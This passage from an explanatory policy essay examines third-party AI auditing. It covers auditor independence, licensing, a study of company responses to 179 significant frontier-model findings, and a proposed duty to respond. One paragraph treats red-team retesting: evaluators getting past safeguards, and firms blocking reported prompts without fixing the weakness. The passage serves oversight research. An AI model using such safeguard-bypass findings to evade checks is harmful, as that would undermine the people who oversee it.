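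The two proposals fit together fairly well. Stein and colleagues include a "publicly appointed" auditor, a private expert whom the state selects. A government could then use skilled people without employing them all, and the auditee couldn't choose a lenient auditor. In the Gujarat experiment, factories no longer chose or paid their auditors, but Illinois and California leave both to the auditee. The two states' ban on tying an auditor's pay to the results is useful, but a company can still replace a strict auditor the following year.

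Rival AI companies already have a small role, because SB 813 requires the agency's working groups to include their engineers. These engineers know which tests a developer could easily cheat on, and they may catch each other's self-serving suggestions. But their companies share an interest in keeping audits cheap and narrow. The law also gives safety experts a place in the groups, and the agency should publish who proposed each criterion.

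### Licences and uninvited auditors

The case for licensing is that anyone can now claim to be an AI auditor, as some New York employers' own departments reportedly did. A customer or a court can't easily tell a careful report from a worthless one, and a bad auditor who loses one client can find another. If the state could revoke their licences, auditors would have more reason to do careful work.

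Critics fear that licensing will shut out academics, journalists and community groups, who have uncovered many of the faults that companies missed or kept quiet. A small team may lack the resources for the paperwork. Companies could also dismiss a finding because the auditor had no licence, whatever the evidence.

A licence doesn't guarantee good work either, as Gujarat's accredited auditors showed. In AI, it is even unclear what a licensing exam should test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it remains very difficult to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. *Key Institutional Considerations* suggests giving evaluators practical tests of skill, as forensic laboratories do. An examiner could give each applicant a model with a planted fault and see who finds it. That would be a much better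 test than a form listing certifications, though it would favour people who are good at finding the kinds of fault examiners plant.

California's register mostly avoids the problem critics raise, because it covers audits of compliance with state law done on behalf of another party. A team repeating Gender Shades would not need to register. But the boundary should be clearer. Another California law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding when users mention suicide. A newspaper might pose as a series of distressed users to test this procedure. It would be testing a system the company needs to comply with state law, and the ban on unregistered audits applies to any "person". A court would probably decide that a newspaper investigating on its own account is not an auditor, but a company's lawyers could still frighten a small newsroom by claiming otherwise.

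The agency can adopt regulations, and it should adopt one stating that research and journalism without a client don't require registration. More generally, a licence should control who can sign an audit that has legal effect and leave everyone free to test products and publish what they find. In financial markets, for example, only a qualified accountant can sign a company's audited accounts, but any journalist or investor can read them and argue that they are wrong.

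Outsiders would still need access and money. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 *system cards*, the reports that developers publish about their models, and found that the developers had done 68 per cent themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some had funding from developers they helped evaluate. If governments also reserve access for licensed organisations, this small group could become permanent.

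### What companies did about 179 findings

Whoever does an audit, it can protect people only if someone acts on the results. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to find out how often AI companies act on the results. They collected 449 reports on frontier AI that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed down the findings.

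| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Results that also met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of these, results with a specific and proportionate public response | 25 |

The other 154, or 86 per cent of the significant ones, had no such response. To count, a response had to be a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, not a general promise to take safety seriously. The company also had to document the measure publicly and explicitly attribute it.

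The study used the developers' own published safety frameworks to decide what might be a safety hazard. This was shrewd, because a company can't easily dismiss a finding as unimportant when its own policy treats that kind of danger as serious. But the frameworks concentrate on catastrophic risks, so the study provides little information about how companies respond to findings of bias.

The main limit of this method is that it misses fixes that companies don't announce. A company may stay quiet to avoid advertising a weakness, helping attackers who are still using older versions, or giving evidence to someone who might sue. Face++, for example, improved greatly after Gender Shades, but if it never publicly credited the audit, this method would have recorded no response.

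If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57 per cent, instead of the 14 per cent that the public can see. The Belfer Center study can't distinguish quiet fixes from inaction, and it describes its result as limited public evidence of a consistent response. The result doesn't show that companies ignored 86 per cent of serious findings.

Other choices could also affect the figure. Coders had to judge whether each response was proportionate, and people may reasonably disagree about that. Companies had only about three months to respond to the latest findings before the study came out. A public response doesn't prove the problem is gone, so even the 25 may include some failures.

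Still, the silence is a problem because a hospital that reads about a dangerous fault in a model needs to know whether the developer has fixed it. Evaluators need to know too, or they may spend weeks testing for a fault that no longer exists. The study also found that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

### A duty to respond

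The study also compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs similar formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. The comparison covers how these bodies work, not whether companies in those industries repair a larger share of their faults. But it helps explain the lack of response from AI companies, because most AI evaluators are private groups or research institutes with no power to demand an answer, and a company that ignores them usually breaks no law.

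One remedy is to let a regulator block a dangerous model. In June 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a system like aircraft regulation, in which the government could stop or reverse a release. According to *Key Institutional Considerations*, a draft bill that Anthropic put to Congress would allow the government to act only on an "imminent catastrophic risk" that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Many of the problems auditors find deserve fixing but would fall far below that threshold.

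*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes a duty to respond, under which a company would either fix each serious problem or give reasons for disputing the finding. The evaluator would then test again, including for new faults that the repair may have caused. A separate panel of evaluators would give an opinion on technical disputes, and any unresolved problem would stay on the record. All four of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in seeing the field grow, but the proposal makes sense whoever does the evaluating.

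The new test has to be large enough to show whether a repair worked. If an evaluator originally got past a safeguard in 3 of every 100 attempts and the company's repair changed nothing, there is still about a 40 per cent chance that 30 new attempts would all fail (0.97³⁰), making the problem appear fixed. With 100 attempts, that chance falls to about 5 per cent. The evaluator should also vary the attempts, because a company can easily block the exact prompts in a report without fixing the underlying weakness.

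A legal duty to answer audit findings would probably be manageable, though companies might object that it would bring a flood of trivial or mistaken complaints. The study found 179 significant findings in 42 months, or about four a month for the whole industry. A legal duty would attract more reports, so somebody would need to sort them first, but a company worth billions of dollars can afford to answer a few serious findings a month. The company could also reply that a finding is wrong.

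A better objection is that a public answer may help attackers. The company could answer the evaluator and a regulator immediately, then publish its answer after fixing the problem, as in computer security. It is harder to decide whether companies should have to answer findings by anyone or only by licensed evaluators. Limiting the duty to licensed evaluators' findings would make sorting easier but would let companies keep ignoring academics and journalists. It would be fairer to decide by how severe the finding is and whether someone else can reproduce it.

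Europe already has a version of this rule for large online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform whose audit is not fully positive has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not following them. Illinois could easily add a similar rule, because its developers will already have to publish their auditors' reports within 30 days, including any recommendations on compliance. The law could require them to publish a response to each recommendation alongside the report, and the next year's auditor could check whether they had done what they promised.
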